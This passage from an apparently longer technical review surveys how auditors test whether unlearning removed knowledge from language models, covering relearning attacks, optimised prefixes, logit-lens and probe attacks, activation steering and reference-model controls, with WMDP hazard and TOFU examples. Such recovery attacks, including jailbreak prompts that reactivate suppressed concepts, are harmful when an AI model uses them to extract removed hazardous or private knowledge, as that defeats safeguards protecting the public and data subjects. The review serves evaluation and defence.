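Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has retained the name of the Orrin Bay ferry. A small ferry could plausibly have any of 1,000 names, 50 of which are flowers, and three of those flowers begin with M. The table lists cues in order, from one that leaves the test valid to one that invalidates it.

| Cue | Example | Chance that a model without the knowledge says "Marigold" |
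|---|---|---|
| Unrelated examples | Questions and answers about soup | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same-topic examples | The names of ferries in other villages | 1 in 1,000, or higher if the names share a pattern |
| Related facts | The owner names every boat after a flower | 1 in 50 |
| Partial answer | The name is a flower beginning with M | 1 in 3 |
| The answer itself | A news story about the *Marigold* | Nearly certain |

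To weigh a right answer, the tester can compare two probabilities:

strength of evidence = P(right answer | cue, knowledge retained) / P(right answer | cue, never learned)

If a model that retained the name would give it 90 per cent of the time, this ratio is 900 after the soup questions, 45 after the fact about flowers, and 2.7 after the partial answer. After the news story it is about 1, so a right answer there is no evidence that the model retained the name.

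A tester can therefore use related facts, but needs a rough estimate of the fraction's denominator. The best way to get one is to give the same cue to a reference model.

### What retraining and optimised prompts can add

Training a model on same-topic examples can raise its score on material it never learned. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors, and its score rose on other TOFU authors it had not been trained on.

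Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in TOFU, which would let a model infer facts about one author from facts about others. The training may also have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either could make an unlearned model appear to retain knowledge it had lost.

Prompts can carry information too. The prefix that Łucki and colleagues optimised against RMU had 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Its capacity was therefore

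100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The WMDP biology test has just under 1,300 questions. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that storing enough answers for 55 per cent accuracy would take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the prefix had room for all the answers that the model got right, but Łucki and colleagues tuned it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also drew the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, whose knowledge had not been removed. As Feng and colleagues write the formula, though, it compares the two models only on the questions used in the search. The most likely source of the other answers is therefore still the unlearned model.

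Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had practically memorised them, then tuned a prefix on that copy using seven questions. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the prefix can inject knowledge.

That is possible, but the ordinary model may have known more biology than its first score reflected, and the prefix may just have helped it choose the right answer letters. A prefix tuned on a copy that hadn't memorised the test would help settle this, but the experiment didn't include one. The result does show that a tuned prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. An auditor who sees a similar rise in an unlearned model therefore can't assume that unlearning had hidden those answers.

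Feng and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, a principle they call minimal information injection. They want researchers to disclose an "injection budget" for each study and hold attackers to it, though they admit that their measures of injected information are rough. An auditor can't determine what a particular prompt contains from a budget in bits, which only limits what the prompt could contain.

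### The form of the answer matters too

Under their other principle, downstream task awareness, a test should cover the different ways people will use the model. With an optimised prefix, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9 per cent when they counted the most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3 per cent when they scored the text the model generated. Similarly, after retraining, letter scores returned to about the original level, but scores based on the probability of each option's full text did not, especially for NPO.

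Feng and colleagues also took two models, one unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on long documents, and retrained each on both kinds of text. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining data matched the format of the unlearning data. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore underestimate what it has retained.

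They also tried a test designed to detect memorised text. For a text y, it finds x*, the shortest prompt that makes the model produce y, and calculates the adversarial compression ratio:

ACR = length of y / length of x*

A high ratio of answer length to prompt length suggests that the model supplied most of the text, because a short prompt can't contain much of a long answer. This reasoning fails when the answer is a single letter, since any prompt is long enough to contain it.

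Feng and colleagues adapted this test to the first 100 questions in each part of WMDP and found that the results depended on the task. The two unlearned models did almost as well as the original when the right letter only had to rank above the other three, but much worse when it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU again reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original's.

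They recommend reporting leakage in several formats side by side. They would also count a memorised text as proof that unlearning failed, but treat a negative result as inconclusive. This seems right as long as the prompt is too short to contain the answer. Recovery in one format is enough to show retained knowledge if a reference model doesn't also improve in that format. A low score for written answers doesn't disprove this, because the unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to write.

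### Telling the model what it has forgotten

The most direct way to supply knowledge is to explain it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this limits what even perfect unlearning can achieve. Their argument relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from a description or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would stop this, but the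 model could no longer recognise zebras.

In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden material, a suitable prompt gives

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

A model that had never heard of tigers could use the definition in the same way, so this isn't a failure of removal. Shumailov and colleagues accept that no unlearning method can do better than such a model. But the developer's wider plan to stop the model from ever reasoning about tigers still fails. They conclude that developers must also filter prompts and answers, although they expect filters to have limits too. They apply the argument only to controlling content and exclude privacy.

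Excluding privacy makes sense because the argument applies only to knowledge that someone can rebuild from simpler parts. Nobody could work out the name "Marigold" by reasoning about boats and flowers, so the user would have to supply it.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested something close to its claim in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. They prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when a question came with its abstract.

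Passing such an open-book test shows little about what is in a model's weights, but failing it is more informative. The researchers also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic, and those models did badly even when given the answer. A model that only lacked the knowledge could have answered from the abstract. Failing an open-book test that the reference model passes therefore suggests that the method is blocking the topic, which may be useful for safety but isn't the same as forgetting.

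### Training on some facts and testing on others

An auditor who uses retraining needs text that can undo suppression without teaching the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, then retrain the unlearned model on one group, T, and test it on the other, V. If nobody could guess the facts in V from those in T, the retraining can't have taught the model the facts in V.

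The method follows from a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) its weights afterwards, and Y the answer to a question. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but if it had been 1949, the unlearned weights should be no different apart from random variation in training. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so accuracy on V serves as a rough substitute.

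They built three sets of facts that models learn in ordinary training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. The full WMDP has pairs of questions about the same fact and groups of questions that rely on the same skill. A deliberately strict filter removed these, reducing the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. In each test, T contained 628 facts and V contained 157.

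Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They unlearned the facts in prose and retrained in multiple-choice format, so the model couldn't pass by forgetting only one format. They tried RMU, GradDiff and training on incorrect answers, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

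For facts learned in ordinary training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. The retrained original model is a good comparison because both models get the same practice with the question format.

The 88 per cent recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's, not the share of lost accuracy that came back, and it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent after retraining, so that the unlearned model scores 61.6. If guessing gives 25 per cent, the unlearned model is 36.6 points above chance and the original is 45 points above, a ratio of 81 per cent. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36 per cent. Correcting for guessing lowers the figure a little, but 81 per cent would still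 mean that most of the knowledge was there.

The result also depends on the facts being independent. To ensure this, Deeb and Roger invented names and gave each a random year of birth. They took a model that had never seen any of these facts and retrained it on group T. Its best score on V was 31.2 per cent, which is slightly above chance, but they took the best result from many training settings on a small test, and that could explain the difference. They couldn't run this check on the other three sets because the model had already learned those facts.

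Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays and then tried to remove them with each unlearning method. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy after RMU, but the recovery rate was under 35 per cent after GradDiff or training on incorrect answers, which may be no better than guessing. An earlier version of the experiment had shown successful recovery, but its data accidentally gave some names more than one birthday. The researchers corrected the error after a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and the result changed.

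Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in ordinary training. If so, TOFU and similar benchmarks could make unlearning look more effective than it is in practice. The evidence comes from only one dataset, but it is a good reason not to rely entirely on planted facts.

In a harder test, the researchers hid the birthdays on purpose. They taught the model the facts by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to forget them by changing only the second half, so the weights that had learned the facts stayed unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays remained at 82 per cent. Retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten group back to 83 per cent. The retraining test can therefore find hidden facts even when the model treats very similar facts differently.

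The retraining test still can't prove removal. If a method hid each fact separately, retraining on T might release only the facts in T. The test also doesn't suit broad skills, such as programming, that can't be divided into independent parts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still uses it to compare methods, applying the same retraining attack to models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. Matching accuracy in this way is fairer than comparing how far each method's score rises, because the rise depends on the starting score.

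### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrain the unlearned model on text about the same subject that leaves out the answers. In one experiment, they taught Phi-1.5 all of TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten authors. They then retrained it on text that named only one book by each author, and asked for the authors' other books.

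After 30 steps of retraining, one unlearned model gave titles missing from the retraining text 40 per cent of the time. A version of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU gave none after the same retraining. Even with only ten authors, this is strong evidence that the unlearned model had retained the titles, because they are hard to guess and the control had the same cue. The success rate fell to 20 per cent after 60 steps. In one example, the model began inventing titles that resembled the one in its retraining text.

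A similar control used copyrighted text. A model had memorised passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. Retraining it on general facts about the characters, written by GPT-4, brought back some passages word for word. Training the pretrained model on the same facts did not increase its overlap with the real passages, which went from 0.145 to 0.141.

Another of Hu and colleagues' Harry Potter tests is less convincing. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the retraining text, then asked the retrained model quiz questions whose answer was Hermione Granger, and it could give her name. But the starting model, Llama 2, had almost certainly been trained on text that mentioned her many times. The name may therefore have come from that earlier training and not from the books that the researchers had added and tried to remove, and their controls don't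 cover this test.

For WMDP, they compared retraining texts with different degrees of relevance. The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy for a model unlearned with gradient ascent.

| Retraining text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Relevant general knowledge in English | 47.79 |
| Relevant general knowledge in German | 43.76 |
| Gibberish | 25.05 |
| None | 24.67 |

The gibberish result shows that extra training alone isn't enough here. But relevant text, unlike gibberish, may both revive old knowledge and teach new biology. The researchers made sure the text contained no direct answers, but they didn't try it on a model without the knowledge, so the table can't show how much each effect contributed.

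Hu and colleagues used an artificial example that better separates retained knowledge from knowledge the tester supplies. They trained a model on lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the pair and retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the retrained model produced it in response to all 100 test prompts, although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. When the pair had appeared only once, the model never produced it, which suggests that recovery depended on how strongly the model had first learned the association.

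*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes that a text's topic matters most for relearning. Earlier comparisons trained models for one pass through each text, so longer texts got more training steps. When the researchers gave every text the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, the advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about the books.

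They then used TOFU to compare retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same sentence form. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other questions about the same authors restored nothing, but retraining on questions with the same sentence form soon brought back the forgotten names.

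The published example from the first set includes the author's full name and birthplace, so that set nearly gave the model the answer. The second set contained only other people's names, yet retraining on it recovered more knowledge, so it is very unlikely that retraining simply taught the model the answers again. An auditor should therefore try to choose retraining examples that match the form of the test questions but use unrelated facts.

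### Running the same cue on a reference model

Few auditors can afford to train a reference model, but O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models and an unfiltered version of the same design. An auditor can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then run the same attack on the result and on the filtered model.

The filtered models' scores show why chance is a poor baseline for WMDP. The "harder questions" in the table exclude 405 that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options.

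| Model | All WMDP biology questions (%) | Harder questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 43.20 |
| Stricter filter | 39.91 | 34.68 |
| Weaker filter | 41.16 | 33.87 |

Someone who always picked the longest option would score 46 per cent on the full test. If an attack on an unlearned version of this unfiltered model raised its score from 27 to 40 per cent, the new score would be no higher than a model trained on filtered data can reach. Filtering may have left some relevant knowledge in that model, but at least part of the recovery could come from better guessing.

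O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much practice with the test format helps. They trained both kinds of model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out any that might contain the hazardous biology. Accuracy on the harder questions rose by 2.07 points for the unfiltered model and by 1.96 for the filtered one. The models had already seen many multiple-choice questions, so practice may help other models more.

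Some attacks produced false recoveries. Altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but did not raise their scores when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology documents also often raised their scores, although correct answers could hardly have come from those documents. On an unlearned model, either result could have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

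These reference models can show whether a method works on one 6.9-billion-weight model, but not whether a company has removed knowledge from its own product. The stricter filter also removed more than 8 per cent of the training documents, many of them presumably harmless, so the filtered models may lack more than an unlearning method would aim to remove. To test its own product, a company could plant invented facts in one copy of the model and keep a copy without them as the reference, though the birthday experiment suggests that planted facts may be easier to remove.

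### Overlap and speed

Auditors should also search the cue for the test answers before they run an attack. An exact word search is not enough, because a paraphrase or translation can reveal just as much. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier study retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked questions that those books answered directly. Deeb and Roger used software to find pairs of questions with similar meanings, then checked the most similar remaining pairs by hand.

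When testers train a model on the forget set itself, as in *BLADE*, accuracy can't distinguish recovered facts from newly learned ones, but the speed of learning might. Deeb and Roger object that speed has no reliable baseline. If a model regains its accuracy in 100 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long it would take to learn the facts for the first time.

A reference model can provide the missing baseline. If it needs 5,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the unlearned model reaches in 100, the unlearned model must have kept something useful. The auditor should use the same text and training settings for both models, and check that they start with similar general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas several hundred steps could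 undo earlier safeguards.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more formal way to measure what training adds. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. Their measure is

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n · L_test

Here ℓ_i is the model's log loss on training answer i, in bits, just before it trains on that answer. L_test is its average log loss on new questions after training, and n is the number of training examples.

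On independent questions with four options, a model without the knowledge starts with a loss of 2 bits per answer. Learning some answers doesn't help it with others, so its loss on each new answer stays at 2 bits and the EDL is zero. If a model has retained the facts and ten examples are enough to make it answer correctly, its loss falls from 2 bits to almost zero, and the EDL is about 20 bits. Twenty bits can't encode the answers to hundreds of independent questions, so those answers must already have been in the model.

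The argument fails if the questions share a rule, because one example can reveal the answers to many others. Donoway and colleagues also show, using simple artificial models, that learning the answer format can produce a rapid early improvement unrelated to the subject. The measure therefore works best with facts like the random birthdays and with models that have already learned the format.

Fast recovery compared with a reference model is good evidence of retained knowledge, but slow recovery is weak evidence of removal. Some methods, such as RepNoise, are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. RepNoise appeared to resist retraining until Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings, which restored accuracy to about the level of the original model after retraining. Damage to a model can also slow recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning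 attack on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little of the forgotten material. Auditors should therefore ask the model general questions both before and after retraining.

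## Reading and probing internal activations

Retraining an unlearned model changes the weights under test. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead leave the weights unchanged, ask the model a question, and look for the answer in its activations.

### From a middle layer to a word

A language model normally turns only its last activation into word probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

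D_l = softmax(W_U · LN(h_l))

As before, h_l is the activation after layer l, LN rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score. D_l is the model's actual prediction at the last layer, and at earlier layers it is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Suppose a toy model has two-number activations and can name three boats. W_U gives the *Marigold* a score equal to the first number, the *Dolphin* a score equal to the second, and the *Heron* a score of zero. When someone asks about the Orrin Bay ferry, the activation after a middle layer is (2, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives the *Marigold* a probability of 67 per cent. Unlearning has trained the later layers to add (−3, 1), so the final activation is (−1, 2), and the model outputs "Dolphin" with a probability of 84 per cent and "Marigold" with 4 per cent.

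The logit lens can also miss knowledge. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a third number that raised all three scores equally would have no effect on the output. The proof in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* relies on directions like this, which can carry any amount of information about an answer without affecting the output. The logit lens uses the same output matrix as the model, so it can't detect them. The proof shows that knowledge can be hidden this way, but it doesn't show that unlearning usually does this.

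### Recovering edited facts from GPT-J and Llama-2

Patil and colleagues used the logit lens to look for facts they had edited out of language models. For GPT-J, they took 587 facts from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements, choosing ones the model knew and could answer in one token. They removed one fact at a time with ROME, making the model output "dummy" instead of the answer. An attack succeeded if the right answer was among its 20 candidates.

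Two of the attacks collect candidate answers from inside the model. One takes the four most probable tokens at each of five layers. The other compares neighbouring layers at ten points and takes the two tokens whose probability rises most, because a suppressed answer often appears suddenly and then vanishes. The text-only attack uses another model to paraphrase the question in four ways, then samples five answers to each version.

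The rising-token attack recovered 38 per cent of the facts from GPT-J, and the paraphrases recovered 29 per cent. On the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, they recovered 63 and 56 per cent. ROME achieved only 75 per cent of the intended change on Llama-2, compared with over 99 per cent on GPT-J, so incomplete editing may explain part of the difference.

In one trial, a different editing method changed nothing, so the researchers were in effect attacking the original GPT-J. The rising-token attack found 97 per cent of the answers, and the paraphrases found 76 per cent. Each attack's success rate on the ROME-edited model was therefore a little under two-fifths of its rate on an unedited one.

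The experiment has no similar check on a model that never knew the facts, so some of the 38 per cent probably comes from guessing. CounterFact asks for facts such as a person's citizenship or mother tongue. In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) found the right answers to two such questions among an edited model's top tokens, and explained that the people's names hinted at the answers.

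### Defending against one attack at a time

Patil and colleagues then tried to make the edits more thorough. The table gives the success rates of their three attacks on GPT-J, using facts from CounterFact.

| What the edit tries to do | Top tokens (%) | Rising tokens (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Make the answer unlikely | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
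| Do the same for five paraphrases too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Keep the answer out of each layer's top tokens | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Flatten the probabilities at each layer | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |

The flattening defence maximises the average entropy of the logit lens distributions:

−(1/|L|) · Σ_l Σ_y D_l(y) · log D_l(y)

L is the set of layers the defence covers, and y runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. The researchers designed this defence against the top-token attack, but it also cut the rising-token attack's success rate from 38 to 2.4 per cent. Keeping the answer out of the top tokens worked less well against the rising-token attack, which it also wasn't designed to stop. On zsRE, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, it reduced that attack's success rate only from 59 to 57 per cent.

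Even after flattening, the rising-token attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time on CounterFact with MEMIT, an editing method that spreads each change over several layers. Flattening also did little against paraphrases, which recovered 18.5 per cent of the answers on zsRE with ROME, compared with 13 per cent after the plain "dummy" edit.

The paraphrase defence worked against paraphrases only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings as the defender. More aggressive editing reduced the leaks but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

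Even the 2.4 per cent figure does not measure forgetting, because flattening removes lucky guesses along with the fact. A model that merely did not know someone's nationality would still rank countries above random words.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that a tester trains on activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which for true-or-false statements calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

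where p is the probability that a statement is true, h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself doesn't change. To see what this adds, return to the third number that the toy model's output ignores. Suppose it is 2 after a true statement about the ferry and 0 after a false one. A probe with w = (0, 0, 2) and b = −2 gives true statements a probability of 88 per cent and false ones 12 per cent, although the logit lens shows no difference between them. For multiple-choice questions, the probe has a separate set of weights for each option.

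A linear probe needs statements that the tester has already marked as true or false. A contrastive probe needs no such labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2022. The tester writes every claim twice, once affirming it and once denying it, and trains the probe to minimise

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two versions. The left-hand term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when the probe favours one version strongly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Swapping true and false throughout barely changes the loss, so the tester still needs a known fact to tell which way round the probe has settled. The probe may also settle on some other consistent difference, such as the wording of the denials.

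*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses a more powerful probe that generates answers. For each layer, the researchers copied the unlearned model's output matrix and trained the copy to produce forget-set answers from that layer's activations. They trained it on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. On WMDP biology, the probes recovered substantial content from models whose own answers scored almost zero. RMU had resisted linear probes in earlier tests, but these probes recovered more from RMU models than from NPO or SimNPO models.

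### What the probe learns from its own training

A linear probe's high score on its training statements is almost no evidence that the model still holds the knowledge. Each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe can almost always fit 200 statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. The tester therefore needs to score the probe on facts that weren't in its training set.

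Held-out questions don't rule out memorisation by the probe if they reword its training questions. A tester can check for this by giving each fact a random label, keeping that label for every rewording, and retraining the probe. If the retrained probe still predicts the random labels of the held-out questions, it has memorised facts from its training questions and is recognising them in new wording.

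The remaining control is to train and test the same probe on a reference model that never saw the facts. Suppose the probe scores 70 per cent on the unlearned model, 50 per cent with shuffled labels, and 64 per cent on the reference model. Only six points of the 70 then suggest retained knowledge, because the probe can reach 64 per cent from the questions or general knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* has held-out questions but reports neither of the other controls. Its TOFU test has 400 questions about 20 authors, and the researchers describe splitting them by question rather than by author. Questions about the same author could therefore appear in both the training and held-out sets, and the probe might learn enough about an author in training to guess the held-out answers. The unlearning in that test was also weak. On the study's measure of correct answers, the original model's ordinary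 output scored only 26.7, and the NPO model's still scored 18.6.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, included a reference model retrained without the forget set. They trained linear probes to predict whether a TOFU question belonged to the forget set, then estimated how much information about membership the original model shared with the unlearned and retrained models. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the shared information was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU, and 0.002 for the retrained model.

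These figures don't measure knowledge of the answers. A model may recognise a forgotten author's name without retaining the author's birthplace, perhaps because unlearning trained it to treat that name differently. The score was still a useful warning sign, since it correlated with the success of later attacks by retraining (0.60 on Llama) and by removing a direction from the activations (0.45).

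### Auditing whole models against a reference

The logit lens assumes that an activation in a middle layer has the same coordinates as one in the last layer, which may stop being true after unlearning. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, therefore add a matrix J_l to translate between them:

z_l = W_U · LN(J_l · h_l)

J_l is the average effect, over ordinary text, of a small change in h_l on the activations at a later layer. The resulting z_l is a list of token scores. The researchers asked questions that implicate a forgotten TOFU author without containing the answer, and kept those where the unlearned model didn't produce any part of the author's name. They then checked whether part of the name appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens inside the model. If A is the share of questions where it did, the audit score is

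(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

so 0 means no more access than the reference model has, and 1 means as much as before unlearning.

In an audit of 398 public models unlearned with eight methods, access was higher than in the reference model in 85 per cent of cases, and the median score was 0.69. The median was 0 for NPO and 0.88 for RMU, although RMU had the least residual information in the audit by Goel and colleagues. The two audits used different models and measured different things, so neither ranking establishes which method removes knowledge best.

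Song and colleagues also tested whether their score predicts how readily forgotten knowledge returns. They retrained some of the models on a few forgotten authors, gave the reference model the same training, and asked about other authors. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But among models that had passed the ordinary forgetting test, the score's correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18. The score also didn't predict which individual facts would return.

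Training a model to lower the score also made the score unreliable. The strongest version of this training reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 per cent. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports better results for PARS, its own method of training against probes. After brief retraining on news articles, PARS scored 26.8 for verbatim recall, compared with 41.5 for NPO, but the two methods tied on TOFU. A developer who trains against an audit therefore needs a different test to check whether the training worked.

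*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score based on replacing activations instead of decoding them. The tester runs the original model on a forget-set question but swaps in the reference model's activations at one layer. If that layer carried the fact, the model becomes worse at predicting the answer. The tester then repeats the swap with the unlearned model's activations. If the reference model's activations lower the answer's score by 4 and the unlearned model's lower it by 1, the layer counts as a quarter erased. The final score is the average over the layers that carry the fact. This method avoids training a probe, but it requires the original, reference and unlearned models.

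### Traces in the weights

Activations depend on the prompt, so a tester may also want to examine the weights directly. The output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

o = Σ m_j · v_j

where the weights contain every v_j and the prompt determines the amounts m_j. Multiplying v_j by the output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found one in Llama-2 that promotes "Harry", "Hog" and "Herm". They collected 285 of these concept vectors from two models and checked that adding noise to each one mainly disrupted answers about its concept.

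Unlearning by gradient ascent or preference training hardly changed the vectors. In Llama-2, the overlap between their top tokens before and after unlearning was at least 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that part of the original mechanism remains, but it doesn't show that the model can still use it.

Hong and colleagues measured how strongly questions activated ten of the vectors. The average was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO, a preference method. Two jailbreak prompts raised the unlearned model's average to 2.03 and 2.16, which suggests that the vectors can still be activated. But the same prompts raised the original model's average by at least as much, so the increase doesn't show that jailbreaks specifically undo unlearning.

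### Why finding nothing proves little

Noise can hide knowledge from a probe without removing it. Suppose the activations for true and false statements differ by 1 on average along some direction, with random variation of standard deviation 0.25. The best probe along that direction would be right 98 per cent of the time. If unlearning adds enough noise to raise the standard deviation to 5, accuracy falls to 54 per cent, which is too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing with only 100 statements. The average difference is still 1, so removing the noise would restore the probe's accuracy. The attacks that blocked the direction added by RMU showed that RMU hides knowledge in this way.

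Unlearning can also add a signal that opposes the answer. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated each neuron's contribution to an answer by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation affects the answer's probability. With most methods, unlearning strengthened the contributions against the answer more than it weakened those in favour. A probe that reads the combined result might miss the answer, even though the original contributions are largely intact.

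Yang and colleagues then retrained the unlearned Llama models on 1,000 general instruction examples, which restored 14 to 33 per cent of the forgotten answers. This only weakly supports their explanation, because they treat 33 per cent as random guessing when deciding how long to unlearn. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set gave stronger results for some methods. The model unlearned with gradient ascent, for example, then answered 68 per cent of the remaining questions correctly.

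The result also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) examined unlearned behaviours instead of facts. After unlearning, one probe still distinguished two contrasting conditions with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. Another, trained to predict which items the original model would "cave" on, did little better than chance, so the researchers left open whether any precursor of caving had survived. A tester should run the probe on the original model too, because a failure on the unlearned model is uninformative if the probe also fails on the original.

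Attacks that alter activations can fail for similar reasons. Seyitoğlu and colleagues replaced the names in a question with unrelated ones, subtracted the average activation on these anonymised versions from the activation on the real question, and added the difference to the model's activations as it began its answer. They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and ranked them by how often their keywords appeared. The ranking's score for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.75 for the "Who's Harry Potter" model, 0.92 for the same model with the added activations, and 0.98 for the original model.

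The same technique didn't help on TOFU. The researchers suggest that a model has many routes to a fact about Harry Potter, but few to an invented author's birthplace. If so, the failure may just mean that steering towards a person isn't enough to recover a narrow fact about them.

### Who could use what a probe finds

Someone chatting with a hosted model can't run a probe, so the knowledge a probe finds matters to them only if a prompt or further training might bring it out. The risk is greater when customers can fine-tune the model, since models that retain more access to the removed knowledge tend to recover it faster.

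For an attacker who has the weights, a tool's usefulness depends largely on how much the attacker must already know to use it. The logit lens requires no known answers, so an attacker could use it to narrow a secret down to 20 candidates. Training a linear probe requires true answers to similar questions, which someone looking for a stranger's address may not have. The probes that Goel and colleagues trained reveal only that a topic was in the forget set, but that could still be sensitive if it shows that a particular person asked for deletion.

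A regulator has the strongest reason to count this knowledge as retained, because the request may be to delete data from the model, not just from its answers. Goel and colleagues therefore argue that meaningful verification requires access to the model's internals, and compare it to auditing a program's source code instead of only trying to break in from outside. But Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats data as either deleted or not, whereas removal from a model is a matter of degree. A regulator would need to decide how far a score can exceed the reference model's before the deletion counts as failed. For one person's request, the test would also have to examine facts about that person, since a whole-model score like the one from Song and colleagues can't show which facts are likely to return.

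## Combining attacks into one audit

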